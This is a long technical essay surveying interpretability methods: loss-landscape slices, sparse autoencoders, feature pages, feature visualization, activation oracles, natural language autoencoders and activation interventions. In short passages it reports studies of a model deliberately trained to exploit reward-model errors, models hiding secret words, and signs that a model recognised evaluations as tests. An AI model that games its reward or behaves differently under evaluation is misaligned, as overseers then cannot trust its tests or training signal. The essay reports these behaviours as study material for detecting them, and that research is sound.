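Machado dos Reis argues that plain decision maps oversimplify a classifier's behaviour, and proposes adding the classifier's confidence, the distance to the nearest boundary and the distance to the training data. This last distance shows which parts of the map are far from the training data, and would be just as useful on a plane through three images.

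### Choosing directions and reporting a slice

The directions should follow from the question.

| Question | Directions | What the slice can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a barrier between two trained networks? | from one to the other | a curved path around the barrier |
| How does a classifier treat blends of known images? | the differences between three images | its behaviour on realistic images |
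| How close is another class? | adversarial directions | an even smaller change that the search did not find |
| How does the loss curve on average? | many random ones | saddles and steep directions |
| Can the loss still fall nearby? | the most positive and most negative curvature | how many other directions curve down |

Plots of the training path usually use PCA axes, because two random directions capture almost none of the movement. These plots have the PCA artifacts described earlier.

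Anyone publishing a slice should state its centre, how they chose and scaled the directions, the range of a and b, and the grid spacing. The range matters because a saddle may be visible only over a small range, and the spacing matters because plotting software fills the gaps between grid points smoothly, even if the function varies sharply there. If the directions are random, researchers should show several planes and state how many others they drew but left out.

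An input slice is easier to interpret if the plot marks real examples near the plane and shades the parts that are not valid inputs, such as images with negative pixel values, as Paiton and colleagues do. The caption of a loss plot should name the data used to compute the loss. When Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard computed the loss from a fresh random sample at every grid point, the bowl for the energy version was lost in noise, while the other version kept its shape.

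A loss plot also needs the most negative and most positive curvatures beside it. In the random plane through ResNet-56, the trained network seems to sit at the bottom of a bowl, but readers could tell that it does not if the caption gave the most negative curvature, −16.4.

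## Summaries by feature: examples, tuning curves and word lists

Feature summaries describe directions one at a time, whereas projections, neighbour maps and slices plot positions. Researchers write an activation as a sum of a few directions, each with a name and a strength. The 4,096 numbers for one token might become "French text 3.1, legal language 2.4, end of sentence 0.8". Olah argued for this kind of decomposition. The decomposition helps only if the directions suit the network, the names are right and the sum leaves little out.

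### One direction per neuron

The simplest option is to treat each neuron as a feature. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested this on the image classifier AlexNet in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. To explain 80% of the variance in one layer, they needed 2,782 neurons but only 42 principal components. Some gap was inevitable, because PCA by definition finds the directions that retain the most variance. In a more informative test, they deleted directions from a layer one after another and measured the network's accuracy on photographs. In most layers, deleting the top principal components lowered accuracy more than deleting the neurons with the most variance.

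They also showed 22 people two strips of images for each direction, one ordered along the direction and one shuffled, and asked which strip changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, people did better on average with principal components than with neurons.

Someone who studies AlexNet neuron by neuron has thousands of summaries to read, each covering a small part of what a layer encodes. There are never more principal components than dimensions, but a network may encode far more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition and usually look for the overlapping directions with sparse autoencoders.

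### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation x using a dictionary of m directions, where m is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. It has two steps:

f = max(0, E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

The first step computes a strength fᵢ for every feature, using a matrix E with one row per feature and two lists of constants, b and c. The second adds up the directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts E, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

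‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every active feature, at a price λ that the researchers choose. Without it, the autoencoder could spread each activation over thousands of directions.

A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) applies TopK to six image models, with k = 38 and up to 7,680 features per model.

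In a small example, activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions. Both b and c are zero, and the rows of E equal the directions, so each strength is a dot product. The activation is (3, 4).

| Feature | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Legal text | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Recipes | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

TopK with k = 1 keeps the recipe feature and reconstructs the activation perfectly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). But 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) is also (3, 4), so a French contract could have produced the same activation. The version that penalizes the sum of the feature activations also selects the recipe feature, because the penalty is 5λ instead of 7λ. Both versions therefore choose the shorter description even when it is wrong. Such coincidences should be rarer in thousands of dimensions, where there is room for many nearly perpendicular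 directions, but the loss does not rule them out.

The penalty also makes feature strengths too small. If λ is 0.4 and only the recipe feature is active, the loss is (5 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 4.8 rather than 5. TopK does not have this problem.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that training a feature dictionary does not reward readable directions. A dictionary that nobody could interpret would score just as well if it reconstructed the activations as accurately with as few features. A person or another model names each feature afterwards by inspecting the inputs that activate it.

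### What a feature page shows

Websites such as Neuronpedia give each feature its own page, which typically shows a short machine-written label and the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Fuller pages also include inputs sampled from the whole range of activation, because the strongest examples can be unrepresentative.

Suppose a feature in an image model has an activation of 10 for dogs, 4 for other pets and 0 for everything else, and the dataset has 10 pictures of dogs and 100 of other pets. The ten strongest examples are all dogs, but the other pets account for 80% of the total activation (400 of 500). *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that a high cut-off can make a layer look uninterpretable when its lower activations make sense, or the reverse. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) proposes describing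 a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The feature in this example would be 6 × dog + 4 × pet, since a dog is also a pet.

If the relevant property is a number, a tuning curve, which plots the feature's average activation against that property, shows more than a list of examples. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) plotted such curves for a token's position in a line of text. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last line break. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activation of one feature rose to a peak near character 62 and then fell.

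They looked for features whose average activation varied most between positions. Searching for correlation with position would have missed many of them, because a feature whose activation rises and falls symmetrically around the middle of the line has zero correlation with position.

Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand such summaries. For each feature, they showed participants nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps marking where it was active in them, and an artificial image optimised to excite it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The median score was 86 for a model trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a model of similar size trained without labels, on a scale where 50 is chance. Other participants described features in words and rated their confidence. Confidence was highest for DINOv2,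 at 3.68 out of 5, although people located its features least accurately and agreed least when describing them.

In an older kind of test, people see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which should have made the task nearly impossible. Participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, when guessing would give 50%. They could apparently rule out the wrong image from the weak examples alone, so the test partly measures something other than what people learn from the strong examples.

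### The BERT illusion

The best-known failure of top-example lists concerns BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model, recorded a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer for each sentence, and then listed the sentences that most activated each neuron.

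The top sentences for neuron 221 among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Each list suggests a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained top examples or a random draw.

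| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The result for random directions is arguably more troubling, because it means a coherent list of top examples is no evidence that a direction is special.

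The geometry of the vectors explains much of this. The four datasets occupy different regions of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. In another dataset, a different group of neighbours is farthest out. The annotators may also have imagined some patterns, since one found 40 patterns in 25 sets and another found 23 in 40 sets.

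BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences in each dataset into five bins by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words occurred in each bin. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the count rose or fell steadily from bin to bin in all four datasets. By chance, about 1.7% would do so in a single dataset, and almost none in all four.

One response is to choose features that are more likely to behave consistently and to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does both. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and it takes examples from a collection of many kinds of text, with at least two kinds represented for each neuron. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in certain contexts.

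The study of BERT used one vector per sentence from one old model, so its percentages do not apply to the features of a modern sparse autoencoder. Researchers should still use its two checks, which are to draw a feature page's examples from several datasets and to find out how coherent the lists look for random directions in the same model.

### Images optimised to excite a feature

For image models, researchers can also create an input that activates a feature instead of searching for one, a method called feature visualization. Software starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Extra rules keep the result from looking like static.

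Optimised images can also show what changes along an axis in activation space. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, chose points along such an axis and optimised an image for each one. In the first layer of the image classifier Inception-V1, one series showed vertical edges becoming steadily finer, whereas a single image from the end of the axis would have shown only the finest edges.

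Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether optimised images excite a network as photographs do. They used the last layer of Inception-V1, where we know what each unit should detect because each stands for one class. If the optimised image for "cat" captures what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats. They measured this similarity in each layer, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

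In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that the optimised image of a cat had about as much in common with photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the optimised images show anything, with almost no effect on the network's accuracy.

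Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical argument starts from the fact that an optimised image is at best the input where a function reaches its maximum. Suppose a unit sees one pixel and outputs 0 for black and 1 for white. In between, its output might rise evenly, jump to 1 just above black, or stay at 0 until just below white, so its output for medium grey could be 0.5, 1 or 0. Guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no rule based only on the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

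This rules out a guarantee that optimised images are informative, but it doesn't show that they are usually uninformative, since trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The measurements on Inception-V1 are therefore stronger evidence, although they cover only one network and one method. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the images useful for exploration, but they advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis and recommend showing real examples alongside them.

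### Machine-written labels

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to name, so language models write most of the labels. OpenAI researchers automated the labeling of GPT-2's neurons in 2023. One model is given the text examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. Another model is given only the label and predicts the feature's activation on other text. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

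A label can score well by predicting the activations on the test text and still be wrong. Suppose a feature responds to quotation marks, and nearly all the quotations in the test text come from news reports. The label "news reports" might then score well, but it would fail on novels. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers acknowledged this problem.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that existing descriptions of neurons in image models predicted the neurons' activations poorly. The weighted sums it proposed scored more than three times as high.

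T-Tech's line-position features are harder to label automatically. The labels often matched the tuning curves only in part, and some sounded plausible but missed the feature's role in tracking position. T-Tech does not report how often this happened. The labels probably fell short because a feature's strongest examples share a position in the line rather than a word or topic, which a labelling model is unlikely to detect from short excerpts. A tuning curve shows the pattern immediately, but someone has to suspect that position matters before plotting one.

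### Lists of promoted tokens

The strongest inputs show what activates a feature. To see what the feature does to a language model's output, researchers multiply its direction d by the unembedding matrix W, which turns the final internal vector h into logits. Adding the feature with strength s changes the logits to

W(h + sd) = Wh + sWd

so Wd holds one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the largest numbers belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most. (Most models rescale h just before this step, which makes the formula approximate.) A feature page usually shows the top ten.

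With a vocabulary of 100,000, that list leaves out 99,990 tokens, and their combined effect can be much larger. In this invented example, a feature strongly promotes ten rare cooking terms and weakly promotes 20,000 French tokens:

| Tokens | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cooking terms | +3 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 French tokens | +1 | 30% | 53% |
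| The other 79,990 | 0 | 69.9% | 46% |

Adding 3 to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e³, or about 20, and adding 1 multiplies it by about 2.7. Dividing each token's weight by the new total then gives its probability. Someone who saw only the top ten tokens would call this a cooking feature, although its main effect is to push the text towards French.

The list also omits the tokens that the feature suppresses most. Even a random direction has a top ten. If its 100,000 numbers follow a bell curve, the largest is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and the tenth largest about 3.7. A histogram of all the numbers would show whether the listed tokens stand out.

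The multiplication measures only a feature's direct effect on the output. A feature in an early layer may affect the output mainly by changing what later layers compute, so it may be useful even if its word list is meaningless.

Researchers can also multiply W by a whole activation from a middle layer, a method called the logit lens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the logit lens can describe an activation only as a weighting of tokens, and a sparse autoencoder only in terms of its dictionary.

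### What the dictionary leaves out

Feature pages omit whatever a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The overall reconstruction error can look misleadingly small when one direction holds nearly all the variance, as in Delisle and Tan's tests on Qwen.

A dictionary can also lack an important feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores a model's responses during training. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, exploiting the reward model. AI agents investigating this version of Haiku did not reliably do better with access to the autoencoder.

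The choice of dictionary is also partly arbitrary. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can learn different features when training starts from different random values. A feature that appears in only one of several dictionaries is therefore a weak basis for a claim about the model.

Continuous quantities cause a different problem. A token's position in a line is a single number, but a dictionary divides it among many features. In all three models for which T-Tech had dictionaries, the top 20 position features had peaks spread over almost the whole line (Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features in a model from Anthropic). Someone reading the feature pages one at a time would learn that one feature peaks at character 62 and another elsewhere, but not that the features together trace a curve.

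The features together still contain the information. T-Tech averaged the activations at each position and projected the averages onto the space spanned by the selected features. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the resulting path nearly coincided with the original along the first five principal components, while GPT-2 had larger gaps. This shows that the feature directions span the curve, but not that the strengths the autoencoder assigns would reproduce it, because the projection doesn't use them. Seeing the curve also required a projection, so feature pages don't replace the earlier kinds of picture.

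Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a "turn-averaged" version.

### Models that describe activations in words

Newer methods do without a fixed dictionary and train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The question contains a placeholder token. After the oracle's second layer, software adds the activation v to the vector h at that token, scaled to the same length:

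h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. The examples covered the instructions given to the other model, yes-or-no classifications, and the words just before or after the activation.

One test of the oracles used models with secrets that the testers knew. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The test was fair because the word never appeared in the text that produced the activations. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method based on the model's internals named it 4% of the time.

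The wording of a question can bias an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10%, and the oracles sometimes produced detailed but made-up explanations. The researchers used a narrower set of training questions than Karvonen and colleagues did, which may have made this worse.

Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, asks no question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short text z. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns z back into a vector, and training reduces the average of

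‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

Both copies are first trained on summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's later output close to that style. In early experiments without this initial training, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code. The researchers also used another model to compare the descriptions' claims about the input with the actual text, and a substantial share were false. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer's description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.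 Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

No text can settle a claim about the model's internal state, so the researchers tested such claims by changing the input and checking whether the descriptions changed as expected. They looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a conversation as a test. These appeared in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, but in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. When the researchers rewrote eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one. Šekrst and Geld object that a vector that encoded only an artificial style or the format of a benchmark would behave the same way.

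A broader objection is that a description can contain enough information to rebuild a vector and still be wrong about what the vector represents. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one published natural language autoencoder by using its reconstructor to choose which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. When the alternative described an activation from another conversation, the reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the true description with a single claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7%.

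This may be because training compares each description with one activation and never with a false alternative. Denamganaï suggests adding comparisons with false alternatives. The test was also generous, since the judge could see the real activation, which a human reader cannot, and the false claims could be refuted from the conversation alone.

Each description covers one activation at one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show the geometry of a representation or how representations combine across layers. A description of the activation for "May" might mention spring or the calendar, but it cannot show that the months form a circle, because that shape exists only in how the twelve months' activations relate to each other.

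## Testing whether the model uses what a picture shows

A projection, a feature page or a probe can establish that activations contain some information, but not that later layers use it. Take a network with two pixels x and y, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = x

h₂ = y

output = h₁

A plot of the hidden layer shows both pixels perfectly, and a probe can read y from the layer without error, but changing y never changes the output.

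Trained networks contain unused information too. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite evidence that probes can detect properties in a model's token vectors that play no part in its output. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2. But when they asked it questions such as which day is two days from Monday, it got 8 of 49 right for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months, while guessing would get about 7 and 12. GPT-2 probably has the circles because of how the words occur in text, and it can't do calendar arithmetic with them.

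To test whether a model uses what a picture shows, researchers change an activation during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete example of such a test. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word should be "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters and only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. To do this, the model needs the current character count, the line width and the length of the next word, but it receives only tokens, without character counts.

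To study the count, the researchers took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count, even though the points for successive counts do not lie along a straight line. The probe needs only one direction along which the count rises steadily, just as height alone is enough to identify a step on a spiral staircase. Its R² therefore does not show how the points wind in the other directions.

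Gurnee and colleagues describe the actual shape in four ways, which they regard as views of the same object.

The first is a set of ten features from a learned dictionary of 10 million. Each is active over a range of counts, the ranges get wider further along the line, and usually two features are active at once. The researchers had begun with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the count and the line width. The project advanced once they had these features, but browsing the features' top examples didn't make their roles clear. Dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on the rewrapped text.

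For the second view, the researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance among them. Interventions can easily remove or edit this six-dimensional subspace, but most points in it don't correspond to any count.

The third view is the twisting curve that the averages themselves trace through the subspace. Its twists include the ripples discussed earlier. The curve made the next step of the calculation understandable. Some attention heads in effect rotate the curve of counts against a similar curve of line widths, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest when the line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together can. But drawing the curve requires knowing which quantity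 to average over, which is easy for character counts and hard for most concepts.

The fourth view is a set of 150 probes, one for each count. Their combined estimate was typically off by about 5 characters. Multiplying their weights by an attention head's matrices shows which counts the head matches with which widths. However, researchers can use probes to detect only the properties they have labelled.

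### Removing and replacing the count

Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses the count, which none of the four views shows by itself. In the first, they set the subspace to zero at one early layer and measured the model's prediction error, which rose a lot when the next token was a line break and little otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no comparable effect.

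The random subspace is a rather weak comparison. In a model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, six random dimensions would hold about 0.15% of the variance on average, so removing them should do little harm. The difference between line breaks and other tokens is better evidence, because general damage to the model would have affected both.

The second intervention replaced the count instead of removing it. If a is the activation in the "aluminum" prompt and μ_c is the average activation for a count of c, the edited activation is

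a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers made this change in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, for many values of c. They set the count at the second-to-last token six lower to keep the two counts consistent. If the model uses the count, it should write "aluminum" when c is well below 40, where the word fits, and break the line when c is higher. Editing only the six dimensions changed the model's decision in this way.

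Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found by PCA may also carry other features because of superposition. They think this is less of a problem here because the count is active at nearly every token, which makes other features less likely to share its directions. I would add that a count of 120 can occur only in text at least 120 characters wide, so its average activation may also contain some information about the text's width.

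A third test changed the prompt instead of editing activations. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. They expected that inserting "@@" into the prompt would disrupt the count, and it did disrupt the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code symbols or separators, and insertions that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence because the researchers used the proposed mechanism to predict the disruption, and the activations came from an actual text.

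### The same curve in open models

In 2026 T-Tech looked for the curve in seven open models and found it in most of them. Three principal components explained 94% to 98% of the variance among the averages, except in GPT-2, where they explained 79%. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 6 in most models, and the first two layers were never the easiest.

| Model | Best R² of a linear probe | Line breaks predicted correctly |
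|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.87 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 63% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.74 | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.72 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 12% to 20% across four sizes |

The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but the larger one predicts line breaks far better, so having a count that a probe can read is evidently not enough to predict them well.

T-Tech ran no interventions, so its results show only what information is present, not whether the model uses it. It also wrapped every text at 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining in a line was always 150 minus the number already used. A probe that can decode one can therefore decode the other equally well. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the line width.

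### Interventions on circles of days and months

The larger models that Engels and colleagues tested could do calendar arithmetic. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers then tested whether the models used the circles to do this arithmetic.

For each layer, they took the activations at the token naming the day, kept the top five principal components and fitted a map from these to a circle. Day number α belongs at

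(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

To change Monday to Friday, the researchers moved the activation to Friday's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. Without the second step, other parts of the activation might still identify the day as Monday, and the model could use those instead.

In the early layers of both models, this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about Friday. It stopped working at around layers 15 to 17 in Mistral, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but the comparison is not quite fair, because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that part could still encode Monday.

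They also tried a plane they had found with a sparse autoencoder, without fitting it to these questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.58 with the fitted circle and 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane. When they reused both at layer 6, the fitted circle no longer worked, but the autoencoder's plane still put the new answer ahead by 2.32. A plane found without using the task is less likely to be an accident of the fitting.

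These tests show that a position on the circle is enough to specify the day in the question, but not that the model finds the answer by moving round the circle. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses the ordinary addition described earlier instead.

Feucht and colleagues established this with several interventions at the last token in layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. They took the part of the activation that carries the sum in "6 + 8 =" and put it into a question about months. The model output February, the month that corresponds to 14. When they put the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. Disabling the 28 neurons that do the addition cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas disabling all the other neurons in that step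 cut it only to 86%.

A circle for the answer didn't appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. So the circle may well help specify the month in the question, as it did in the study by Engels and colleagues, while the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

### Moving along a curve or straight across

If activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 from the centre. The model may never produce an activation at that midpoint.

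In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 activations over questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To test how much the path between answers matters, they replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points from one answer to another, first along the curve and then along a straight line.

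Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-adjacent days, which the paper calls "teleportation". Unrelated tokens also sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The researchers fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gives without intervention, and measured how natural the steered outputs were by how far they were from it. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a path along this curve of natural outputs and checking whether those activations followed the curve of activations.

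| Task | Distance from natural outputs: along the curve | Distance from natural outputs: straight line | Match with the activation curve (R²): path found by search | Match with the activation curve (R²): straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

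Following the curve gave more natural outputs in every task. In a small video model of a car on a hill, the car also moved smoothly when the researchers followed the curve, but became blurred or ambiguously placed when they cut across it. The reverse test is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers searched only 32 of the 64 principal components in which they had fitted the curve, so the path couldn't stray very far.

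This is a strong reason to follow the curve when steering a model. It is weaker evidence that the model itself uses the whole curve, because layer 28 of 32 is close to the output.

### Smooth outputs from states the model may not use

Suppose h₀ and h₁ are two activations just before the logits, and someone moves from one to the other in a straight line. Ignoring the final rescaling, the logits at a fraction t of the way are

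W((1 − t)h₀ + t h₁) = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁

so they change evenly from z₀ to z₁. If Monday starts 5 ahead of Tuesday and ends 5 behind, Tuesday's share of their combined probability rises smoothly from 0.7% through 50% to 99.3%. This happens whether or not the halfway point means anything to the model. Smooth outputs from a late layer are therefore poor evidence that a concept varies continuously.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday test at an early layer. They fitted the ring in the same way, but changed the activation of the word for the day at layer 2, so that the rest of the network could process the change. The output now moved in steps, barely changing near each of the seven days and changing rapidly in between. The same happened with the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. This test alters the day named in the prompt,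 whereas the earlier one altered the answer, but the result still undermines the inference from smooth outputs to a continuous ring.

The gaps between days might still represent something, such as the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day's activation slightly towards the previous and the next day. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

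They then asked the model to predict the hour of an event and moved the day's activation halfway round to the next day. The predicted hour changed by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model represents the time of day, but not along the ring.

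When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days, so they did not fill the gap between them.

Gupta and colleagues also checked ordinary web text, using nearly 50,000 excerpts that end in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered and seemed to fill the gaps, but this was because the surrounding text shifted all the days together, without moving any of them round the ring. When the team replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions, seven separate clusters remained.

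I find this fairly convincing for weekdays, but the evidence from the steps has two weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that the logits of the weekday names account for a good part of the pattern, and that it isn't yet clear whether low sensitivity to small changes reliably marks the states a model normally reaches. They also note that weekdays are discrete, so a ring of colours might behave differently.

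### Waking an unused pathway

An intervention can make an irrelevant property look important. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b). Coordinate a is 1 for questions about Monday and −1 for questions about Tuesday, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate b is always 0, but the output equals b, so changing b would change the output.

Someone now tests the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. A probe along v separates the days perfectly, because v includes the first coordinate. To give a Tuesday activation Monday's position along v, we have to add (1, 1):

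(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, which wrongly suggests that the model uses v to represent the day. The information about the day came from the first coordinate, but the output changed because of the second. The model never connects the two, and no real input produces (0, 1).

A simple check is to compare the edit's effect with that of replacing the whole activation. Replacing the Tuesday activation (−1, 0) with the Monday activation (1, 0) leaves the output at 0. If editing a small subspace has a larger effect than replacing everything, the edit has probably activated an unused pathway. The circle interventions of Engels and colleagues passed this check on average, because their effect was close to that of replacing the whole activation and did not generally exceed it.

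The risk is greater when software searches for whichever subspace changes the output most successfully. Feucht and colleagues used such a search, but they also showed that the subspace they found for addition worked on months and could be traced to particular neurons. Their evidence from steering the model with the repeating features of the sum is weaker, because they had to make these features ten times their normal strength, which may have pushed activations well outside their usual range.

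Removing information can cause the same problem. If a coordinate always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 erases its information but also gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Setting it to its average, 10, is usually safer, but a combination of individually ordinary values may still be unlike anything in training.

Interventions can also fail to detect information that the model uses. If two parts of an activation carry the same information and either is enough, removing one may not change the model's output.

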